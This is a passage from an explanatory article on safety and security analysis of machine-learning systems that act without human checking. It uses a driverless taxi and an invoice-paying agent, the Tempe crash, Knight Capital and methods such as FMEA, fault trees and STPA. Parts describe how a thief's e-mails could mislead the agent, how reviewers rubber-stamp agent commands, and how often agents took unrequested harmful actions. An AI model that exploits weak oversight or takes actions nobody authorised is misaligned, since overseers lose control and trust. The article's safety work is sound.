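# Safety and security analysis of machine-learning systems that act without human checking

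## Full automation, safety analysis and security analysis

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Many such systems only advise people. For example, a radiologist looks at the scan that the software flagged, or a clerk edits the reply that it drafted. Others steer vehicles or move money without anyone checking their outputs first. Analysing the safety and security of a system that acts unchecked means finding out, before it goes into use, whether it could do serious harm, either by accident or because somebody manipulates it, and showing that the remaining risk is low enough to accept. The methods come from two older disciplines: safety analysis, developed by engineers of aircraft, reactors and industrial machinery, and security analysis, developed by computer specialists. Both largely assumed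 that someone could write down what the system was supposed to do, which nobody can do completely for a trained model.

### Two invented systems

Two invented cases make the definitions in this field easier to judge. In the first, a driverless taxi carries passengers around part of a city. Staff in a control room can see where the taxi is, but they cannot brake it in the second or so available to avoid hitting someone. In the second, a software agent pays the bills in a company's accounts department. It consists of a large language model (a model trained on text to produce text) with access to the mail system and the bank. The accounts manager sees a list of the day's payments the next morning.

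| | Driverless taxi | Invoice-paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Cameras, radar, lidar (distance measurement by laser), satellite position, stored map | Suppliers' e-mails and attachments, purchase orders, supplier records with bank details |
| Actions | Steering, accelerating, braking, pulling over | Matching invoices to orders, updating supplier records, ordering bank transfers, answering e-mails |
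| Operating conditions | A mapped city district, by day and night, without snow or thick fog | Genuine invoices from suppliers already on the company's books |
| Worst outcomes | Death of a pedestrian, cyclist or passenger | Large irreversible payments to a thief; exposure of suppliers' bank details |

Operating conditions are the stated circumstances for which the developer designed the system. Driving engineers call them the operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. Stating the conditions helps only if something keeps the system inside them. The US National Academies' study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a detector that uses satellite positioning to identify the road and cameras to measure light and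 detect fog. The car will not drive when the conditions are outside those stated. But if the detector contains a trained model, it too will make errors. Conditions are harder to check for the invoice agent. A thief who has taken over a supplier's mailbox writes from the right address, so nobody can establish that an invoice is genuine just by reading the e-mail.

### Full automation belongs to a use, not a product

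A system is used in full automation when its output takes effect without a person who has the time, information and authority to stop it. The same product can be used with or without full automation. For example, a company may have a clerk open each invoice and release each payment that its agent prepares. If the company drops the release step, even temporarily, it is using the agent in full automation, although the model is unchanged.

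The best-known scale of automation is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) through 1 (driver assistance) to 5 (full driving automation). At Level 2, the car controls both steering and speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take control at any time (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *Levels of Automation*). From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, though a Level 3 system may still need a person to take over. A Level 4 system handles that fallback itself within its domain, and a Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could (EVKX, *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*). The invented taxi is a Level 4 system.

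SAE International assigns the level to the feature engaged at the time, not to the vehicle, which fits the idea that automation is a property of a use. But the scale differs from the definition above in two ways.

The SAE levels are based on the role that the design gives each party, so a driver who stops paying attention still counts as the driver. That makes sense for assigning responsibility, but it is a poor guide to what will happen to a pedestrian, because nobody can stop the outputs of a Level 2 car while its driver is asleep. If a careless customer could change a car's classification, no manufacturer could say in advance what it was selling, but a safety analysis can account for inattention without changing the classification. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international standards bodies, requires the people who draft safety standards to consider "reasonably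 foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that results from readily predictable human behaviour. Drivers predictably look away, so analysts have to cover the minutes in which nobody is supervising, even if the manufacturer still calls the car Level 2.

The other discrepancy is automatic emergency braking. SAE leaves it off the scale because it intervenes only for a moment and does not take over the driving. But the brakes act before a driver could override them, so it counts as full automation under the definition given here, if only for a second or two. That seems right, since hard braking for no reason on a motorway is dangerous precisely because nobody has time to prevent it.

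For software agents there is no settled scale, and not even a settled meaning of the word. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the field and found that researchers apply "agent" to systems that merely call a tool as well as to systems that pursue an objective over many steps. Graded scales of automation are much older than these systems; the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. For agents the framework adopts five levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who name each level after what is left for the user to do:

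- As *operator*, the user directs everything and the agent helps on request.
- As *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point.
- As *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- As *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs consent to a consequential action.
- As *observer*, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

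Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has more autonomy, in their sense, than an agent that has many powerful tools but asks before using them. So a company can lower the autonomy of its invoice agent without waiting for a better model.

The accounts manager in the example is an observer, so the agent is at the top of the scale. The level below, approver, is harder to classify. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", where a user who has lost interest approves whatever comes up. A manager who releases several hundred payments with one click could stop any of them but has no information about them. That manager is an approver on the five-level scale, yet the payments are fully automated by the definition above. On the other hand, an observer's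 off-switch could keep a use from being fully automated if every payment waited in a queue for an hour and somebody competent was reading the queue. The analyst can therefore start from the level that a developer reports, but still has to look at what the person concerned can know and do before the output takes effect.

### Harm, hazard, threat and attack

An ISO/IEC guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Money that goes to a thief barely fits this definition, so an analysis of the invoice agent should explicitly count financial loss as harm. The guide defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. For a system that acts, it is more useful to define a hazard narrowly, as a state of the system that can lead to harm in some foreseeable circumstances. A taxi is in such a state when it is moving at 40 km/h and its internal picture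 of the road is missing a pedestrian. Whether harm follows depends on where the pedestrian walks.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The guide divides the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the taxi, these are roughly how often people cross in front of it, how often it fails to notice one of them, and whether anybody can brake or jump clear in time. Car engineers call a person's chance of preventing the harm controllability, and full automation removes most of it. Residual risk is what remains after all protective measures. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still carry some risk. It recommends avoiding the adjective "safe" where it adds no information, for example by writing "slip resistant floor-covering" instead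 of "safe floor-covering". Following this advice, a report would state how rarely the taxi hits people, and on which roads, instead of calling it safe.

For trained models, a damaging failure is any behaviour of the system that causes serious harm, whether or not a component broke. This differs from the everyday engineering sense of "failure", in which a part stops working, as when a sensor dies or a cable snaps.

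The glossary entry *threat* from NIST, the US institute for technical standards, defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation or a person through an information system, for instance by unauthorised access or the alteration of data. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone or something may, in wording that NIST reproduces, "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system's services, resources or information, or to compromise its integrity, availability or confidentiality.

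That definition of attack fits break-ins better than deception. Someone who sends the agent a false invoice gains no unauthorised access, since the agent's job is to read incoming e-mail. Someone who wears a jacket with a pattern that confuses the taxi's cameras doesn't touch a computer at all. Both arguably compromise the system's integrity, but it is simpler to use a broader term, adversarial manipulation, which means deliberately shaping a system's inputs, training data or surroundings to make it misbehave. Adversarial manipulation also enlarges what CISA's *Explore Terms* calls the attack surface, which is all the ways an adversary could get into a system and cause damage there. The taxi's attack surface now includes the street, and the agent's includes e-mail from anyone.

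Safety analysis covers what can go wrong by accident, and security analysis covers what someone could make go wrong. The underlying weakness is very often the same, and NIST's *threat source* entry covers both the intent to exploit a vulnerability and a situation that may trigger it by accident. For example, an agent might treat the bank details in the newest message of an e-mail thread as the current ones. A supplier could trigger this weakness by forwarding last year's invoice by mistake, and a thief could trigger it on purpose by replying to the thread. The likelihood of the supplier's mistake is easier to estimate, because past records give some indication of how often suppliers make such errors but are of very little use in predicting the actions of a thief who has found out how the agent works and can choose when to act.

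### Why a trained model resists the usual analysis

The National Academies describe the usual steps of a functional safety assessment, the established procedure for equipment whose correct operation protects people. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate the risks and devise mitigations. They then write safety requirements, build the system to meet them, verify and validate the result, monitor and maintain it in service, and document the whole process. All of these steps depend on correct and complete knowledge of the system, and building, verification and validation depend particularly on the written requirements. For a lift, one requirement might be that the doors stay shut unless the cabin is level with the floor, which an engineer can trace through every branch of the control program.

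Nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, so developers can't write a full specification for "brake for pedestrians." The National Academies make the same point about specifying that an image contains a car. Developers instead supply training examples, which serve as the specification. This specification is never complete, because nobody can collect an example of every combination of camera image and lidar reading. For inputs the examples don't cover, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. Some learning algorithms satisfy this assumption poorly, and researchers are still trying to state it precisely.

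The study draws most of its examples from vision and robotics, but its argument applies at least as strongly to the invoice agent. The company may specify in plain English that the agent should pay only invoices that match a purchase order. But the model receives this instruction as input text, and training does not guarantee that the model will follow it for every e-mail a supplier or thief could write. The company has usually never seen the training data either.

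A trained model can therefore make errors even when no part is broken. Such a weakness is called an insufficiency, and the National Academies describe several causes. The training data may have gaps, or people may have labelled it incorrectly. A model may also rely on an accidental cue. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for bears.

A subtler cause is the training goal itself, which is usually to minimise average error. In an invented example, one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, and a detector misses half of the wheelchair users but only 1% of other pedestrians. Its overall miss rate is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 50%, or about 1.05%. A second detector that misses 1.1% of all pedestrians, wheelchair users included, has a worse average. Training to minimise average error would therefore favour the first detector, although it is far more dangerous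 to wheelchair users. If the taxi company then extends its service to the streets around a rehabilitation clinic, the first detector's average miss rate also rises, even though its code and sensors are unchanged.

Such a mismatch between the training data and the conditions in which the system is used is called distribution shift. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with very different patients. Even a small change can reduce performance. The National Academies also describe a drone race in which a controller that had learned by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers altered the track slightly, human champions easily outperformed it.

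Formal methods can prove mathematically that a model's answer will not change under certain narrow kinds of tampering, such as changes to an image's pixels below a fixed total size, but these methods do not scale to large networks. In practice, verification therefore relies on testing.

The most promising repair that the National Academies discuss is to build the specification from scenarios. Designers divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of situations, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and include the attacks that the system must withstand. For each scenario they set an accuracy target, which can be stricter where errors would do more harm, and collect enough data to reach it. A model can then no longer meet its specification by doing well on average while failing in rare cases, at least those in the catalogue. Because a city street also produces situations outside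 any catalogue, each component needs a novelty detector, which compares new inputs with what the model learned in training. But a model learns only the features that its training task required, so the detector will miss a new kind of object that differs only in other features. The study finds that nobody can check before deployment whether the training data covered all the important kinds of variation.

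Ordinary software rarely has a complete specification either. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop of some thirty specialists, acknowledge that many of the problems they discuss also affect conventional systems. But they find that symbolic methods, in which a program reasons with explicit rules, are often easier to inspect and verify than machine learning, which tends to scale better. When a conventional program misbehaves, an engineer can usually find the faulty line and decide whether the code or the requirement was wrong, but there is often no such line to find when a learned component misreads an image. The difference may be one of degree, but it is large enough that the National Academies judge current learned components to fall short of safety-critical standards, and Farrell and colleagues still describe the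 assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

### The questions an analysis must answer

For a fully automated use, the analyst first has to establish what the system may do, under which operating conditions, and whether anyone really could intervene. The next step is to identify what serious harm could follow and which behaviour of the system would cause it, including behaviour in which every part works as built. The analyst also has to consider who might want to cause that behaviour and what they could reach, such as the training data, incoming e-mail or the street where the system operates. An attacker might be able to exploit the same weakness that an accident would expose, and an attack or an accident might set up the other. The analyst then has to say how much risk is tolerable and whether the tests are strong enough to show that the system stays below that level, given that they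 cover only some of the situations it will meet. Because the model may still fail, the analyst has to determine what outside it would limit the damage, and whether those safeguards would still work in the circumstances that made the model fail. Finally, someone has to combine the answers into a safety case, which is an argument that an outsider can examine, and keep checking it as the system and its surroundings change.

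## What changes when no person checks the output

Engineers demand more evidence for a system that acts unchecked than for one whose outputs a person reviews. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. People who check a system's outputs catch some of its errors before they do harm.
2. If nobody checks, those errors take effect unless something else stops them.
3. A machine can repeat an error faster than people can react, and every copy of the same model is likely to make it.
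4. The developer therefore has to find beforehand the errors that a person would have caught on the spot, and either prevent them or limit the damage.

The effect of removing a human checker depends on how many errors the checker was catching. Suppose the invoice agent handles 400 invoices a day and gets the bank details wrong on one in 1,000, and that a clerk who looks at each payment catches 80% of these errors. A wrong payment then goes out about every twelve days with the clerk, and every two or three days without. In general, if *p* is the agent's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that the checker catches, errors get through at a rate of *p*(1 − *c*), and removing the checker multiplies that rate by 1/(1 − *c*). The factor is 5 for a clerk who catches 80% of errors but only about 1.05 for one who catches 5%. An analyst can't infer *c* from the fact that someone has the job title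 "reviewer".

Averages also don't show whether errors happen together. A forged letterhead that fools a clerk in one branch may not fool a clerk in another, because they have different habits. But copies of the agent all run the same model, so an e-mail that misleads one will probably mislead most of the others. Even if the yearly number of wrong payments stayed the same, more of them would fall on the same day.

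### How a car standard counts the driver

ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, makes the human check part of a calculation. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and expresses how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could do harm. E4 means roughly more than a tenth of its operating time.
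- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and expresses whether the driver or other people on the road could avoid the harm. At C1 at least 99% of them could, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard sets the levels out in a table, but for ratings above zero, the sum of the three numbers determines the level. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

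Take a fault that freezes the computer processing a car's camera images, so that the car carries on at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian. The collision could kill, which makes the severity S3, and a car in a city is near pedestrians for much of the day, which makes the exposure E4. The controllability depends on who is driving. An engineer might rate three versions of the car like this:

| Role of the driver | Controllability | Sum | Level |
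|---|---|---|---|
| Steers and brakes by hand; the computer only assists | C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| Supervises, and has to notice that the car is not braking | C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| There is no driver | C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

Removing the driver raises the level from B to D, although the fault is no more frequent and the injuries are no worse. The standard also counts the ability of other road users to avoid harm, but to claim C2 the taxi company would have to show that nine in ten people in front of a taxi at 40 km/h get out of the way, including those who are looking at their phones and those who can't run. That might be possible for a taxi moving slowly out of a parking bay, but at normal speed the company could defend only C3.

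An Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) sets how rigorous development has to be, rather than giving a failure probability. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that enough rigour is assumed to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. They counted 83 software methods in the ISO 26262 standard, which recommends each method more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. They then calculated what share of the verification and testing methods would still be usable for a learned component, giving more weight to strongly recommended methods. Without a specification, about half of each kind remain usable. With a specification but a model nobody can interpret, nearly all of the testing methods remain usable but only about a quarter of the verification methods. A neural network that recognises pedestrians usually has both problems.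 Removing the driver therefore means that such a component needs the most rigorous development, even though many of the prescribed methods don't apply to it.

ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. A companion standard covers cases where a detector misses a pedestrian even though nothing is broken, and rating accidents and attacks together requires further methods. The point about the driver applies to these cases too, because the harm to the pedestrian is the same whatever the reason the car failed to brake.

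### The safety driver in Tempe

A rating of C1 or C2 assumes that the driver is watching. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. In the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US transport accident investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera:

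| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her previous movements at each switch | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
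| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The employee was therefore the main protection in an emergency. The company had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

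The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. The employee in the driver's seat had completed three weeks of training and could take over at any time by braking or steering. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she didn't see what was in front of the car until about a second before impact. By the definition used here, the car was in full automation while she looked down, because she did not have the information she needed to stop it.

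The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it listed Uber's failure to guard against automation complacency among the contributing factors. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine too little because it usually works. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the driver had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Supervisors had video of their drivers but rarely looked at it. An analyst who relied on the driver to prevent collisions would have needed evidence that drivers still watched the road after repeating the route that many times.

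*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on the control of industrial plants, cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. People who only monitor also lose the skills needed to take over, and they usually have to take over when something is wrong and the job is harder than normal. They also need time to learn the current state of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

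Bainbridge also identified a problem that better training cannot solve. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. She concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The same reasoning applies to a driverless taxi about to hit someone.

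### Reviewing an agent's actions

Reviewing a software agent should be easier than supervising a car, since the agent can wait for an answer. Many programming agents wait for permission before running a command that might delete files or send data elsewhere. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, reports that users of the company's own programming agent approved 97% of such requests. That rate proves little, because most commands are harmless.

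In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. They did not tell the testers what the experiment measured. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

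Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default in its product, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working in a test environment, and people protecting their own files might look more carefully. But the decline within a session is what one would expect from vigilance research. It may also reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion in place of one's own judgement. Unlike the employee in Tempe, who wasn't looking at the road, these testers approved a dangerous command that was on the screen in front of them.

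Testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through, so adding the human check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. Testers refused a smaller share of those 116 commands (about 5%) than of the whole set, so an analyst who assumed that human and automated checks fail independently would overestimate how many commands the two block together.

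However, people check some things more carefully than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. A plan describes the work in terms the user understands and comes up once, whereas permission requests come up dozens or hundreds of times a day. For the invoice agent, this suggests that a manager would do better to study the few payments to changed bank accounts than to click through all 400. A manager who spends an hour on the full list has nine seconds per payment, which is enough to read a name and an amount but not to telephone a supplier. If the agent has already replaced the supplier's bank details with a thief's, the payment on the screen looks the same as a genuine one.

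Users can also switch the check off. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's agent start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience. A company may therefore require its programmers to review every command and still run the agent fully automatically for much of the week.

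### Errors at machine speed

Even a person who is watching an automated system can be too slow to prevent serious losses. The stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The software responsible was conventionally programmed and used no machine learning. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, a technician had updated the program that sent orders to the stock exchanges on only seven of eight servers. The old code on the eighth no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled. It produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, roughly 1,500 a second.

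People at Knight had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails referring to it, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw an unusually large number of shares building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy, and they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. While trying to fix the problem, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there as well.

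If the loss had built up evenly, the firm would have lost about $10 million a minute, or about $50 million if someone had taken five minutes to understand the problem and disconnect the system. The invoice agent is slower, but it can run all night. A thief who sends forged requests to change the bank details of 200 suppliers on a Friday evening may have the money before the accounts manager opens the list of payments.

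### When a person counts as a check

An analyst can count a person as protection against a particular hazard if that person has four things:

- *Time.* The interval between the moment when the error becomes visible and the moment when harm becomes unavoidable must be longer than people need at the end of an ordinary shift. An alert 0.2 seconds before a collision fails this condition.
- *Information.* What the person sees must differ between a correct output and a wrong one. A payment list that shows only the new bank details fails, but a list that shows the old details next to the new ones might pass.
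- *Authority.* The person must be able to stop the action without asking anyone, and without being punished for false alarms. A clerk who has to release 300 payments a day to meet a target has this authority only on paper.
- *Skill.* The person must know what to do and must have done it recently. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical.

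The definition of full automation mentions only the first three, but skill belongs with them. Knight's staff had the authority to change the servers, but their changes made things worse.

A person can be an adequate check against one hazard but not another. Staff in a driverless taxi company's control room can't stop a taxi that is about to hit someone, but they can help one that has been stuck at roadworks for two minutes. Calling the taxi "supervised" would be misleading without saying which hazards the supervision covers.

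Meeting the four conditions makes it possible for a reviewer to catch errors but doesn't show how often the reviewer will. A company can measure that by planting errors, such as forged invoices whose payment the bank will block, and counting how many the reviewer stops. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators then stop trusting the system. The planted errors therefore have to be rare, so a reliable figure may take months to collect. Until then, the cautious assumption is that *c* is close to zero, even if the law requires a person to oversee the system.

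### When removing the person lowers the risk

People also make mistakes. The NTSB told the US Senate that human error caused the large majority of the 36,560 road deaths in the United States in 2018. If a machine makes fewer errors than the people it replaces, requiring a human driver or reviewer could lead to more deaths.

Let *h* be the rate at which the checker introduces new errors. The total error rate is *p*(1 − *c*) + *h* with the checker and *p* without, so removing the checker lowers the rate whenever *h* is greater than *pc*, the rate of errors the checker catches. Suppose the clerk who catches 80% of the agent's errors also retypes account numbers and gets one in 500 wrong. The clerk prevents 0.8 errors per 1,000 invoices and adds 2, so the company would have fewer errors if it let the agent pay invoices unchecked. The case for removing the checker becomes stronger as the system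 improves, because *p* falls and, if people become less attentive to a machine that rarely fails, *c* falls too.

The figures for *h* and *c* are not equally easy to get. Crash statistics include drivers' errors but not the collisions they avoided, for example by slowing down for a child who looked about to run. A comparison that counts only errors will therefore make people look worse than they are. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a related point, treating variability in how people work as an asset without which few of the usual remedies for human error would work.

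Anthropic has some evidence from real use in favour of replacing manual approval with an automated check. Among sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, and a model graded the harm, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap. More importantly, both groups had a check, so the result supports replacing a weak human check with a stronger automated one, but not removing checks altogether. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

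The objection therefore holds if the company has measured *p*, *c* and *h* in the setting where the system will work, and if the errors a clerk prevents do about as much damage as the errors a clerk adds. An attacker can upset both conditions. If a thief finds a message that misleads the agent, *p* might jump from one in 1,000 to one in 100 for a week. The same clerk, still mistyping one account number in 500, would then prevent 8 errors per 1,000 invoices while adding 2. The errors would also differ in damage, because a bank will often reject a mistyped account number, while the thief's account is real and may be empty by the next morning.

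## Damaging failure: finding the ways a system can do harm

Most errors of a trained model do no harm, whether or not a clerk checks the results. The taxi may classify a litter bin as a pedestrian for a tenth of a second, and the invoice agent may misspell a name in a reply to a supplier. A failure is damaging if it causes serious harm, so an analyst can't tell whether a system is prone to damaging failures by counting its errors or checking that every component works.

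### Accuracy and danger

A hypothetical test runs two pedestrian detectors for a taxi on the same 10,000 street scenes. In 200 of the scenes, a person is in the taxi's path.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Person present and detected | 190 | 160 |
| Person present but missed | 10 | 40 |
| Nobody present, false alarm | 190 | 20 |
| Nobody present, no alarm | 9,610 | 9,780 |
| Accuracy (correct answers among all scenes) | 98.0% | 99.4% |
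| Precision (real people among all alarms) | 50% | 89% |
| Recall (detected people among all people present) | 95% | 80% |

Detector B is more accurate, but it misses four times as many people. Detector A's extra errors are false alarms, which can also cause harm, because a taxi that brakes hard unnecessarily may be hit by the car behind. Let *m* be the average harm from a missed person and *f* the average harm from a false alarm. Detector A then causes total harm of 10*m* + 190*f* and detector B causes 40*m* + 20*f*, so B does more harm whenever *m* is more than about 5.7 times *f*. B is almost certainly more dangerous, because a miss can kill someone, while most needless stops only annoy the passengers.

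Replacing accuracy with recall doesn't solve the problem. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey from the University of York, cites earlier work showing that high or low recall does not directly mean safe or unsafe operation. For example, detector A's ten misses might be people ten metres ahead, while detector B's forty might be people sixty metres ahead whom it detects half a second later. At 40 km/h the taxi could still stop for all forty, so B would be safer despite its lower recall.

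*Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on building systems with machine learning, treats accuracy as a matter of reliability, which is how rarely a component makes mistakes. It uses a gas tank to show how reliability differs from safety. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve can make even a thin-walled tank safe. Engineers have to work out how an automated system could do harm before they can know where it needs a similar safeguard.

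### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system and works towards the harm. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, describe it in four steps. The analysts set the scope and divide the system into blocks. They list each block's failure modes, which are the ways it can go wrong. They then trace the causes and effects of each failure mode. Finally, they rate its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect in time, and combine the ratings into a risk priority number. Companies usually rate each item from 1 to 10 and multiply. Part of an FMEA for the taxi might look like this:

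| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | Image freezes | The taxi drives on with an old picture of the road | 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 |
| Pedestrian detector | Misses a person | The taxi does not brake | 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 |
| Pedestrian detector | Reports a person who isn't there | The taxi brakes hard and the car behind may hit it | 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 |

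Multiplying the ratings can mislead by giving a dangerous failure and a minor one the same score. A frozen camera image, which could kill someone, scores 60, but so would a frequent minor fault rated 3 × 4 × 5. Analysts using FMEA also spend time on failures that endanger nobody, which are labeled "unreliable but not unsafe" in slides published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers.

For a trained model, the bigger problem is that the failure modes are too coarse. "Breaks" describes a cable's failure almost completely, but "misses a person" covers every situation in which the detector might fail, from a child in dark clothes to someone carrying a mattress. Engineers can see from the row that a miss would be serious, but not when to expect one.

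FMEA also examines one part at a time. The Uber crash in Tempe involved both the software's changing classifications and its one-second pause in braking. An analyst could have rated each behaviour tolerable in its own row and never considered the two together.

### Fault trees

A fault tree works back from a harm or hazard to its causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile. Analysts put the harm or hazard at the top and its possible causes below it. They join the causes with AND if all of them are necessary and with OR if any one is enough, and break each cause down further until they reach basic events. They then look for the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the event at the top.

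Suppose the taxi brakes if either its camera detector or its lidar detector reports a person. The top event is that the taxi fails to brake for somebody in its path, and there are four basic events:

- *C*: the camera detector misses the person.
- *M*: mud covers the camera.
- *L*: the lidar detector misses the person.
- *B*: the brakes fail.

The tree is then ((*C* OR *M*) AND *L*) OR *B*, and its minimal cut sets are {*C*, *L*}, {*M*, *L*} and {*B*}. A brake failure is enough on its own, while mud on the camera matters only if the lidar detector also misses the person. FMEA would have listed all four events without showing which combinations are dangerous.

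The method starts from a known harm, so a team that never thinks of the taxi stopping in front of a fire station will not draw a tree for it. The AND in the example can also make the system look safer than it is, because two detectors trained on similar data may well miss the same person.

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) object that fault trees and FMEA are used to find accidents that begin with failures, and that assigning probabilities to those failures assumes they occur at random, which is not true of software or people. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software used signals from sensitive sensors on the landing legs to determine when to switch off the engines. Unfolding the legs also produced a signal, which the software requirements did not mention. The sensors and the software both worked as designed, but the software treated this signal as a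 touchdown and switched the engines off 40 metres above the surface.

An engineer could still have written "software misreads leg movement as landing" at the bottom of a fault tree. But thinking of that entry is hard, because a method for finding what might fail gives engineers little reason to look at parts that work.

### STPA: unsafe control without a broken part

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson began developing in 2004, treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and uses feedback from it to form a process model, its picture of the state of the process. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) attributes the lander's crash to the computer's process model, which had the spacecraft on the ground while it was still in the air. The invoice agent can illustrate STPA's four steps.

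*Losses and hazards.* The analysts list the losses that the people concerned want to prevent, and then the states of the system that would lead to those losses in the worst circumstances. The invoice agent's losses might be:

- L-1: The company loses money that it cannot recover.
- L-2: Suppliers' bank details become public.
- L-3: A supplier stops delivering because the company hasn't paid.

The hazards could then be:

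- H-1: A payment order names an account that does not belong to the supplier (L-1, L-3).
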